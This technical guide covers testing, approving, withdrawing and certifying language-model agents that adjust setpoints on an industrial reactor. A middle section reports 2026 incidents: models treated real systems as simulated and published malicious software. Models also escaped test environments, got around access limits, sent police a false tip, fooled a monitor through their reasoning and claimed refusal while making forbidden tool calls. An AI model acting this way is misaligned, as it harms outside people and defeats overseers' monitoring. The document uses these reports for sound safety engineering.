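People also seem to look harder at larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of its plans, but 3% of its individual requests. Some of that difference must be due to routine requests being mostly harmless, but it still supports Microsoft's recommendation in the Singapore Consensus to send people only the uncertain or high-impact actions. On the reactor, the admission check could handle small setpoint changes alone, and an operator would review changes of tuning or mode. The operator might then get two requests a week instead of twenty a day. The small changes would have to be safe without anyone reviewing them.

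Approval requests also compete with alarms for operators' attention. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested alarm prioritisation on a simulated formaldehyde plant, mostly with engineering students. Prioritisation reduced errors in the scenario with a flood of alarms but made no significant difference to error rates in the two quieter ones. An agent should probably stop sending routine requests once alarms start to pile up.

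When a write needs a person's approval, the operator could enter the value they think is right before seeing the agent's. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang et al. (2024) found that pilots benefited from an AI system's recommendations when they were already reasoning from the situation towards a decision, and that support throughout the task encouraged this kind of reasoning. Refusing a write should also take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

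*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that approvers have the expertise to judge the agent's output, rotate between tasks to limit fatigue, and not benefit from saying yes. A production manager with a target to meet is therefore a poor choice to approve a write that reduces cooling margin to increase production.

The owner can then measure whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the evidence to collect, including how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also describes inserting deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they can take effect. A plant could mix one a week in with the real proposals. If the approvers stopped 29 in a row, the owner could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 10 errors of the kind tested. The result would not cover kinds of error that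 nobody thought to test.

If the approvers miss most of them, or accept every request within two seconds, the agent is acting autonomously even if it is configured to require approval. The owner should then set the agent's limits as though nobody were approving its writes.

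## Testing the agent and extending its authority in stages

An owner who can't count on approvers to catch bad writes needs evidence that the agent rarely proposes them. Tests can provide some of that evidence, and it makes sense to start with those that can't harm the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise starting on infrastructure designed for testing, where crude simulations allow quick repetition. Testing then moves to realistic equipment outside production, and finally to production. The learned controller at Yokkaichi was tested in roughly this order. For a language model, it helps to divide the testing into six stages, because each exposes faults that the others miss.

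### From old records to live writes

Replay tests the agent using only the plant's records. The owner gives the agent a year of the reactor's readings, alarms and maintenance tickets, stops at chosen moments and asks what it would write. Ordinary software compares the answers with the permitted range and with what the operators did. This finds lost minus signs, misread units and answers that change when the same moment is repeated. Replay can't show how the reactor would have responded to the agent's writes. If the operators stayed at 80 °C at noon and the agent would have chosen 82 °C, the readings after noon only show what happened under the operators' setting.

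In simulation, the agent changes a reactor's setpoint and receives the resulting temperature. This exposes faults that build up over several writes, such as the agent and the PLC overcorrecting for each other. Engineers can also test conditions that nobody would deliberately create in a real plant, such as a stuck cooling valve in August or a ticket with a hidden instruction. But a simulator would not reveal a reaction that its builders didn't know about, like the one at T2.

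The next stage uses real controllers. Engineers load the control program onto a spare PLC, connect it to the broker, and wire its terminals to a computer that imitates the sensor and the valve. They can then pull out a network cable halfway through a write, restart the broker, or switch the loop to manual and see whether the agent's writes stop. The agencies note that virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter. Engineers can find faults in timing and connections at this stage, but they can't learn how a real jacket collects scale or how operators react.

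During silent running, the agent reads live plant data and proposes writes, which the broker records and discards. The operators don't see the proposals, so the proposals can't influence them. Live data has gaps, noise and badly worded tickets that a simulator's author wouldn't think to include. As in replay, though, the agent's proposals don't affect what it reads next.

The agent's writes first affect the real reactor when people start approving them. Engineers can then compare the reactor's response to each write with the simulator's forecast. They should judge the agent by all the writes it proposed, including refused ones, because if an approver refuses a write of 95 °C, anyone who checks only the PLC will miss the agent's error.

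In the last stage, the agent can make a few reversible writes without approval while a full crew is on shift, perhaps two a day with values between 79 and 81 °C. This stage shows how the agent performs when nobody filters its proposals, but rare failures may not appear for years.

The criteria below are illustrative figures for the example reactor.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
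| Replay | 3,000 proposals contain no dangerous one, and repeated moments give equally safe answers | Engineers can't explain a bad proposal (choose another model or task) |
| Simulation | The reactor stays in its safe envelope in every fault from the hazard study, over many varied runs | The agent misreads ordinary data (return to replay) |
| Real controller, simulated plant | The broker refuses every forbidden write, and the PLC keeps control after every lost connection | The PLC responds differently from the simulator (correct it and repeat the simulation) |
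| Silent running | 3,000 proposals contain no dangerous one, over a period that includes the hottest weeks and a start-up | The plant enters a condition the simulator lacks (add it and repeat the simulation) |
| Approved writes | The reactor responds as forecast for several months, and approvers catch the planted errors | The agent proposes a dangerous write (return to silent running) |
| Unapproved reversible writes | Clean results justify more writes or a wider range | The agent causes a demand or a handover to the fallback (withdraw write access) |

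### How many clean writes a target needs

The figure of 3,000 comes from a simple calculation. If each write has the same probability p of being bad, independently of the others, the chance that n writes in a row are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 clean writes, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are bad. The reactor's limit is much stricter, at 1.37 bad writes in 100,000. Showing with the same confidence that the agent meets this limit takes about 219,000 clean writes, or 30 years at 7,300 a year. A single bad write raises the requirement to about 346,000 writes, or 47 years.

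Counting hours instead of writes gives a similar answer. The weakest SIL limit for continuous demand is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that an agent does better, the owner needs 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about safety software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered reliability targets like those for airliners, around one failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take more than 340,000 years of testing. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and assuming they fail independently, because no feasible experiment could confirm that assumption at such low failure rates.

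Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a clean record says about the future. If the owner has no other evidence, the chance that the next m writes are all good after n good ones is roughly:

n / (n + m)

An agent with a clean first year on the reactor therefore has only about an even chance of a clean second year.

The targets in these papers are up to 10,000 times stricter than the reactor's. Demonstrating that the reactor's target has been met is slow and expensive but not hopeless. There are also three serious replies to the argument.

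### Getting by with less evidence

Simulation can run enough trials, but it is better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. At one minute per write, 219,000 writes take 152 days on one simulator and about a day and a half on 100. These writes count as independent trials only if they differ in ways that matter. Repeating fifty scenarios with slightly different temperatures until they total 219,000 runs doesn't produce 219,000 independent trials. The mix of simulated scenarios must also match conditions at the live plant, or the measured failure rate won't apply there.

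Another reply is that owners rarely start out knowing nothing about the agent. Suppose earlier tests have made the engineers 80% sure that the agent's error rate is at the limit, and they think the only alternative is a rate of 1 in 10,000. About 18,000 error-free writes, or two and a half years, would then raise their confidence to 95%. If the alternative is 1 in 20,000, which is harder to tell from the limit, they need about 43,000 writes, or nearly six years. The saving is large, but somebody has to justify the 80% figure it depends on. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this kind of reasoning but doubted that anyone could support the strong prior beliefs that extreme targets require.

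The best reply is to rely less on the agent by making the integrity claim for a simpler component, such as a permissive with two conditions. Engineers can test such a permissive fully and calculate its failure rate from hardware data. The next table uses the risk-reduction factors discussed earlier.

| Check between the agent and the reactor | Bad writes the agent may propose | Clean proposals needed | Time at 20 a day |
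|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 in 100,000 | 219,000 | 30 years |
| In the ordinary control system, factor of 10 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 21,900 | 3 years |
| Permissive built as a SIL 2 function, factor of 100 | 1.4 in 1,000 | 2,190 | 16 weeks |

For bad writes that the check's rule doesn't cover, the owner is back in the first row.

The same arithmetic can set the pace at which the agent's authority grows. The reactor has room for 0.1 demands a year from the agent, so:

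permitted writes a year = number of clean proposals × factor of the check ÷ 30

After 3,000 clean proposals, an agent is allowed 100 writes a year if nothing checks them, or 1,000 if the ordinary control system does. The last stage therefore starts at only two writes a day. The rule depends on the agent behaving on the live plant as it did in the tests.

### Agents that treated real systems as simulated

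Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. In September, Anthropic analysed four in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

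Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only when they described the environment as a simulation in their reasoning, which was correct in this case.

These percentages don't predict how often an agent would misbehave in a plant, because the test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the task was to attack computers. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But in related tests involving ordinary software and data work, Mythos 5 still tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

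The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had minimal real-world effect, but they are closer to an agent's everyday work. Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own web tool. Claude Haiku 4.5, while performing made-up tasks on random web pages, sent police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, in an incident that Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates to 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic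 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions omits whatever its author didn't think of, which is why the broker works from a list of permitted ones. The police also objected that the tip took two months to be detected and reported. To catch errors sooner on a plant, somebody should review the agent's writes every day.

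Simulated results can therefore mislead an owner in either direction. A model that treats the simulated reactor as unreal may take risks it would avoid on the real plant. Anthropic also warns that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. A live plant may also resemble a test, especially if the instructions still contain wording from the simulator or the tags have names like TEST_01.

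The owner can measure some of this by taking 1,000 moments from silent running and presenting them to the agent again through the simulator's interface. If the agent's proposals differ more between the two interfaces than between two runs of the same moment through one interface, the owner should give little weight to its clean record in the simulator.

The tests should also include tasks that the agent can't complete within its limits. For example, an operator might ask it to cut cooling water by 20% on an August afternoon, when no permitted setpoint would do so safely. The agent should report that it can't. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a security exercise that combined conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and it saw no sign of behaviour this serious in its checks before release.

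Monitoring software should assess the agent's actions and ignore its explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's reasoning made them look like part of a simulation. The same monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

### Refusing in words while acting through tools

An agent's replies can also misrepresent its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models forbidden requests in areas such as pharmaceuticals, finance and computer infrastructure. They recorded the final reply and the tool calls separately, and used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls. Every model sometimes refused in its reply even though it had made the forbidden call. This happened 219 times in roughly 5,800 runs even when the models were instructed to check that an action was authorised.

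None of the tasks involved a physical plant, the tools were simulated and exposed no real data, and the models date from early 2026 or before. But the same fault would spoil a plant test. An assessor who reads "I can't raise the setpoint above the limit" would record a pass even if the broker had just received a request for 95 °C, so the score has to come from the broker's log.

Cartagena and Teixeira also compared runs in which software blocked forbidden calls with runs in which it only recorded them. Blocking reduced leaks of private information but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. An owner therefore can't expect blocking to reduce these attempts, and should count each blocked call as a failure by the agent even though it never reached the PLC.

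### When a change resets the count

The 3/n formula applies to a fixed agent, so even a small change to the agent starts a new count. Cartagena and Teixeira added three sentences to the models' standing instructions, urging either caution or generous use of tools. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied with the wording, by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. A sentence that an engineer adds to make the reactor's agent more helpful could have a comparable effect.

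A new model version may behave differently in ways that tests don't show. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. Safety tests showed only a small difference, within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found the version without the exercises more usable, so the company released that one. It now says that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. A plant owner with far fewer tests could easily miss a similar difference.

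Models that keep learning in service are even harder to test. The technical report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the earlier verification. Continued learning can also favour common conditions over rare but critical ones.

Frequent model updates limit what the owner can learn from live experience. If a vendor replaces the model every two months, the reactor's agent makes about 1,200 writes between versions. Even a perfect record shows only that fewer than 1 in 400 are bad. The owner can still use the old version's record as prior evidence, but can't simply add its count to the new version's. Running a fixed model on local hardware avoids forced updates, though the owner then has to maintain it.

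Process plants already have a procedure for such decisions, called management of change, in which staff review and authorise a modification before anyone makes it. The process safety rule of OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, requires this for changes to technology, equipment and procedures, but exempts a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification. A new version of the language model shouldn't qualify for this exemption, though a new pump of the same type may, because no specification describes the old version's behaviour closely enough to compare the two.

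| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| New model version, or new settings for the old one | Replay, then every later stage |
| New wording in the standing instructions | Replay and simulation, then silent running |
| New tool or wider range | Hazard study, then simulation |
| New source of text, such as another contractor's tickets | Simulation with planted instructions, then silent running |
| New recipe, jacket or sensor | Update the simulator, then repeat the simulation |
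| Narrower range in the broker | Test the broker on the spare PLC |

When the stages are repeated, the later ones can be shorter if the owner has kept the test cases and earlier results. Meanwhile, the agent can continue advising, or the old version can continue writing to the control system if the vendor still supports it. The contract should guarantee notice of updates and enough overlap between versions to finish the tests. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise requiring vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and giving the operator control over when AI features are on.

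### Withdrawing the agent

Owners should write down the conditions for withdrawal before granting write access, because a team that has come to depend on the agent will be reluctant to lose it. The agencies recommend thresholds at which a plant defaults to non-AI control. On the reactor, software outside the agent should cut off its writes at once if:

- the monitor hands control to the fallback, or a safety function acts;
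- the broker refuses three requests in a row;
- a reading that the agent needs is too old, or two sensors disagree;
- the model, instructions or tool list differ from the approved versions;
- the PLC contains a change that the broker and the operators' records don't explain.

The limit on refusals is needed because an agent may keep trying actions that have been blocked. When researchers replayed the package incident with a classifier blocking dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. After three consecutive refusals, Anthropic's coding tool asks the user what to do. A stale reading may require only a pause until the sensor works again, but an unexplained change in the PLC should be investigated.

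One demand caused by the agent is enough reason to withdraw it, even though an acceptable agent may occasionally cause one. An agent at the reactor's limit has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing a demand in its first year. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 2. An early demand is therefore much more likely to come from an agent well over the limit.

Returning to conventional control should be easy on this reactor, because the PLC never stopped controlling the temperature. The broker cancels any waiting requests, the PLC restores 80 °C, and the operator compares every setting the agent could change with the last known good state. A plant where the agent adjusted several loops together needs more care, because restoring them one at a time may create a combination of settings that nobody has studied. Engineers should work out the order in advance and test it on the simulator.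 The agencies want the plant's existing safety and incident procedures to include the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system.

Withdrawing an agent is harder when it does work that people used to do. At Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the valves by hand nearly 100 times a day before the learned controller took over. A plant that withdraws such a controller after four years needs people on every shift who can still make those adjustments, and some of the operators may never have made them.

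Many plants would struggle with a longer loss of automation. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* cites this figure, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The figure is based on respondents' own estimates, and some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of their operations going. Losing an agent is a smaller problem than losing the control system, but an attack can disable both.

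Owners can test whether operators can still run the reactor without the agent by having them do so for one shift a month. This also keeps the withdrawal procedure in working order. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and these shifts are a good time to practise. Once a year, an exercise longer than 48 hours would show whether every crew can manage, including the night shift and whoever covers for illness. If a crew can't run the plant without the agent, the owner should return the agent to an advisory role until that crew can.

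## Whether a learned component can be certified

An owner could skip many of these tests if an independent assessor had already examined the agent and certified it as reliable enough. Plants buy safety controllers and pressure sensors on this basis. The certificates are based on IEC 61508, whose methods assume that people wrote down what the software should do before they built it. Nobody did that for a language model, so the methods are of little use for assessing one. Smaller learned components may be easier to certify, and the rules for both are changing.

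### What an assessor examines

The IEC publishes IEC 61508, but independent bodies such as Germany's TÜV companies certify components against it. According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an introduction by the consultancy Gofore, makers can then reuse an assessed component in several industries.

Part of the assessment concerns random hardware failures, such as a sensor's electronics wearing out. Engineers can count these failures and calculate a PFDavg from them. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from NTNU, explains that the standard also requires a minimum amount of redundancy, because optimistic failure rates can make a design look better than it is. Suppose 75% of the failures of the reactor's pressure sensor are either safe or quickly detected. If the sensor is a simple device with well-known failure modes, one is enough for a SIL 2 function under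 the usual method. If it contains software and nobody can list every way it might fail, the plant needs two at the same 75%, even though such a sensor is far simpler than a language model.

Systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification or the program rather than from wear, need different treatment. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of Part 1 of the next edition, states that engineers generally can't quantify the probability of such failures. The standard instead lets developers claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if they satisfy all the requirements, which become stricter at higher levels. The draft of Part 3, on software, calls the resulting measure of confidence systematic capability (IEC, 2025).

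Lundteigen illustrates the software work with a function much like the one on the example reactor:

1. The specification states that the software must trip the reactor on high pressure.
2. The architecture assigns the measurement to an input module, the decision to a particular safety PLC and the valve command to an output module.
3. The detailed design identifies the sensor, the valve and the exact channel that each one uses.
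4. Programmers write the logic in a suitable language, with restrictions on features that are hard to verify.
5. Testers check each module, then the modules together, and finally the whole function against the original requirement.

An assessor can pick any requirement and ask for the corresponding code and test. On a process plant, independent reviewers also have to assess the installed safety system before start-up and at regular intervals afterwards, for example every five years. They check a sample of the main documents, including the hazard study and the training records.

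### The steps a language model can't supply

A language model consists of ordinary code and a very large set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The code can go through the steps above, but the weights mostly can't.

| Step | The reactor's feed shut-off | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Close the feed when the pressure passes a fixed limit | Training data shaped the behaviour, and no document describes it in full |
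| Design | Small modules, each with a defined job | A documented structure, but no known part that holds one particular rule |
| Review | An engineer reads the logic | Engineers can read the code that runs the model, but can't check the weights in the same way |
| Traceability | Each requirement leads to a piece of code and a test | A requirement can lead to a test, but not to the weights responsible |
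| Testing | Values on both sides of the limit, and every path through the logic | A tiny sample of the possible inputs |
| Change | An analysis shows which modules need new tests | New training may alter any behaviour |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row in an annex. Performance tests, interface tests and configuration management also work for AI. Coding standards suit the libraries that run a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Formal proof can cover parts of the code but rarely a whole AI application.

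The specification is probably the hardest gap to close. The report's example is a system that must detect every pedestrian on a road. That goal is simple to state but hard to define, because the definition has to cover all the possible cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. "Save cooling water without making the reactor unsafe" is similar, because much of the difficulty is in deciding what is unsafe.

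An owner could write a more precise requirement, for example that no setpoint outside 76 to 82 °C may reach the PLC. Engineers can specify, review and test that rule completely. But the broker enforces it, so a certificate for the rule would cover the broker, not the model.

### How the 2010 edition treats AI

The current edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of software design techniques. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the standard's guidance as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at any higher level. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

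Both readings are probably too broad. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and that a developer who still uses it should justify the choice. The label therefore makes the technique hard to justify but does not ban it. The row's title also refers to AI that corrects faults, which is a narrower use than performing the safety function.

Even a vendor who could justify ignoring the row on AI would gain little, because the standard's other requirements would still apply. Among these, Lundteigen lists four properties that are hard to demonstrate for a learned system: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour.

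### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 offers a less absolute way to judge a learned component. It combines a class, which depends on the methods available to show that the technology is safe, with a usage level, which depends on how close the AI is to the safety function. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, and its clause 6 presents this classification only as an example.

In class I, developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, no known methods achieve that reduction.

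One product can contain elements of different classes. The libraries that run a neural network may be class I, but the report considers a deep learning model more likely to be class II or III. It doesn't classify language models specifically, but a general-purpose one probably belongs in class III today, because nobody has shown a set of methods that closes the gaps in the table above.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the reactor |
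|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | Decides when to close the feed |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making automatic decisions | Looks for faults in the pressure sensor |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Helps to write the shut-off logic |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decision by the function | Helps to write a diagnostic display |
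| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Changes the temperature setpoint |
| D | Outside, with no effect because of separation and control of its behaviour | Summarises exported plant data |

Developers can apply the existing standards to class I technology at every level. Class II technology at levels A1 to C also needs a suitable set of extra requirements. According to the 2024 report, no suitable set was yet known for class III at those levels. At level D, the ordinary methods of risk reduction are enough for every class.

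At levels A1 to C, the scheme also requires the AI to finish learning during development. It may keep learning in service only at level D, because its changing behaviour can't affect the safety function there.

### Where an agent falls in the scheme

An agent that reads the pressure and decides whether to close the feed is at level A1. If its model is class III, the scheme offers no accepted way to show that it is safe enough. A long record of correct decisions wouldn't by itself change the class.

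The setpoint-writing agent is outside the safety function, but it can still affect how often the function has to act. TR 5469 gives an AI technique that changes this demand rate as an example of level C. If the agent uses a class III model, it therefore falls into the same gap as an agent that controls the shut-off valve directly.

That seems harsh, because the safety function can stop a bad setpoint, but nothing in the SIS can compensate for a wrong decision by the safety function. According to a note in the report, level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. The reactor's agent wouldn't qualify if it caused 0.73 demands a year, because that rate raised the accident frequency to about four times the target.

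An agent can reach level D if separation and control of its behaviour keep it from affecting the safety function. *Assurance in a connected world*, a set of slides from the British engineering institution IET, describes level D systems as those that a hazard analysis can show do not affect safety. An agent that summarises data exported through a data diode is the clearest case, provided nobody uses its summaries to make safety decisions.

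An agent that writes setpoints might also qualify, though this takes some interpretation. The engineers would have to show that no sequence of permitted setpoints could cause a demand in any state of the plant, and enforce those limits with equipment built to safety standards. The broker's fixed range isn't enough for that, but a permissive that also tests the water temperature comes closer. In the IET slides, safety for class III likewise has to be assured outside the AI.

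The level depends on the agent's connections as much as on its model. If an engineer gives the summarising agent a tool that writes setpoints, the agent moves from level D to level C even though its weights are unchanged.

### What the third edition changes

The final votes on Part 1 and Part 3 (software) of the new IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but the public entries for Part 1 (IEC, 2026) and Part 3 (IEC, 2026) record no result or publication. The 2010 edition therefore remains the one to cite in a contract, unless the parties agree on a draft.

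The drafts that IEC circulated in February 2025 differ in how they treat AI. The draft of Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in development. It mentions class III only in a note, which allows safety integrity levels (SILs) to apply to the hardware that runs such software. A computer could therefore carry a SIL claim even if nobody had assessed the language model running on it.

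The draft of Part 3 lists classes II and III together and applies to both. In the version that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment, notes refer readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 "for further details" but leave out the condition that Part 1 attaches to class II. Read on its own, Part 3 therefore seems to include language models in the standard's scope.

That reading is weak because Part 3 must be used together with Part 1, and Part 3's foreword limits its material on AI to references to outside guidance. The inconsistency may be an editing error, since the two drafts also cite different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. In IEC's draft of Part 4, one of the numbers cited in Part 1 belongs to a term about checking software tools.

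The 2026 entry for Part 1 still lists a clarification on AI among the main changes and still leaves the detail to outside guidance. The list of main changes for Part 3 no longer mentions AI. Neither list shows how the final text treats class III, so an owner should compare the published scopes of both parts before accepting a claim that the new edition covers a language model.

Part 3's new requirements for offline support tools may matter sooner. Developers use these tools to build a safety system, but the tools don't run in it. A language model that drafts safety logic would be one. Engineers would need grounds for trusting its output, for instance by checking the output without relying on another tool. Part 3 also has an annex on "data driven systems". Judging by its headings in the 2025 draft, the annex covers systems that engineers configure with parameters, not machine learning.

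TS 22440 is meant to supply the missing requirements for AI. BSI describes it as the work of a joint group from the international committees on AI and functional safety. DIN, the German standards institute, says Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and for AI used in development. All three are relevant to an agent's owner.

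According to the Serbian standards institute, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is still some way from publication. If the new IEC 61508 keeps the 2025 wording and appears before TS 22440, developers of class II components will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

### What regulators require

Gofore notes that IEC 61508 isn't harmonised under any EU directive, so complying with it doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that a product meets EU law.

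The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Their makers can't approve them without a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that stops learning before delivery is "self-evolving". An agent that only adjusts a setpoint to save water would normally fall outside this category because it doesn't perform a safety function.

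The EU AI Act applies more broadly in some sectors. Its high-risk category includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose malfunction endangers people or property. An agent that doses chemicals at a waterworks might therefore qualify even if the plant has a separate safety system. The example reactor isn't in one of the listed sectors, though other parts of the Act could still apply.

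Providers of these high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, but for critical infrastructure they can generally assess their own compliance. A declaration under the Act is therefore not an independent safety certificate. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so owners should check the consolidated text for the date in force.

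In September 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint considerations on AI in nuclear applications. They say that the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and on its degree of autonomy. As in TR 5469, the model is assessed together with its use, and vendors get no general approval to carry from one plant to another.

### What existing certificates cover

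No certificate for a language model performing a plant safety function appears to be public. Certificates exist for equipment around a learned model, and they are easy to misread as covering the model itself.

TR 5469 describes TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained neural networks, as certified, but doesn't give the standard or level of the certificate. TensorRT converts a trained model into a form that can run efficiently on a particular computer. Certifying TensorRT to any standard doesn't certify the models it runs, because a model that has learned to open the wrong valve will still do so even if TensorRT works perfectly.

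Lundteigen describes a conventional certificate that shows the level of detail to expect. TÜV SÜD certified a safety controller from ABB's 800xA family under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. The certificate covers the product's reliability, and a safety manual specifies how engineers must use the product. They may use one graphical language up to SIL 3 but another only up to SIL 2, and safety programs in the text language may not contain loops. An owner who ignores the manual can still build an unsafe function from certified parts.

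The 2025 draft of Part 1 notes that the standard can apply to a part of a safety function but gives no final SIL to that part. The phrase "SIL 2 certified AI" is therefore incomplete even for a well-made component. Before relying on such a certificate, an owner should find out:

- whether it covers the trained model, the software that runs it, the hardware or only the maker's procedures;
- which standard, edition and safety function the assessor used;
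- which version of the model the assessor examined, and whether an update ends the certificate;
- which inputs, operating conditions and additional safeguards the safety manual requires.

A certificate that leaves out the model gives no evidence about the agent's decisions. It may still be useful, since a certified computer is less likely to corrupt a good command.

### Certifying only the conventional layer

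The most cautious position is to leave the agent uncertified and certify the equipment that limits it. On the reactor, this means the permissive, the safety function and any monitor that the safety calculation relies on. Engineers can test these fully, and their certificates stay valid after model updates, as long as their safety claims don't depend on how the old model behaved.

Refusing to certify learned components could allow preventable accidents, because a learned component might catch something that no written rule covers. For example, it might detect a pattern in the temperatures before they cross a fixed limit, or a person in a place where a light curtain can't work.

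Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that if he had to defend using AI in safety today, people would ask why he took the risk. He adds that one day he might instead have to explain why he hadn't used AI that would have prevented an accident. Some people, he notes, think that day will never come, and others think it has already come for simpler applications.

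This is a good argument for learned protection where it demonstrably works better, but it applies much less to the reactor's agent. The agent's purpose is to save cooling water, and leaving it uncertified removes no protection the plant already has. A learned alarm that gives an extra warning can also improve safety without a certificate, as long as the safety calculation leaves it out and operators don't come to depend on it.

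### Certifying narrow, fixed components

Supporters of a middle course would certify learned components that have a small task, a limited set of inputs and fixed weights. These are the best candidates for class II. TR 5469 cites existing standards for detecting people, which divide the task into measurable functions, such as returning a value within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels. Engineers can test that requirement whether or not the software was trained.

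Suppose a small neural network on the reactor estimates the remaining cooling capacity from four measurements: the tank temperature, the water temperature at each end of the jacket and the water flow. If engineers divide each measurement into 50 steps, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, combinations. At a thousandth of a second each, a computer can test them all in under two hours. Engineers can't do the same for an agent that reads maintenance tickets, because people can write an almost unlimited number of different tickets.

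The calculation understates the work, because the engineers also need the correct answer for each combination, and a network can behave badly between two tested points. Scale buildup or a failing sensor may also produce conditions that the four measurements don't distinguish. If a simple physical formula gives the correct answers, the plant could use it instead of the learned component.

Operating history could supply some of the missing evidence, but even hardware requires a lot of it. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida's suggestion that field data should cover 30 million hours in at least ten applications. A thousand identical devices would need 3.4 years to collect that much. She warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the data. This is manageable for a frozen estimator, but not for an agent whose vendor replaces the model every few months.

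This position is the most likely to produce useful certificates for learned safety functions, especially once TS 22440 is available. It offers little help to someone deciding about a general-purpose language model. Freezing the weights stops the model from changing, but it doesn't supply a specification or reduce the range of text the model may read. A vendor would have to narrow the task and inputs so far that a smaller, purpose-built model would often be better.

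### Replacing fixed levels with a safety case

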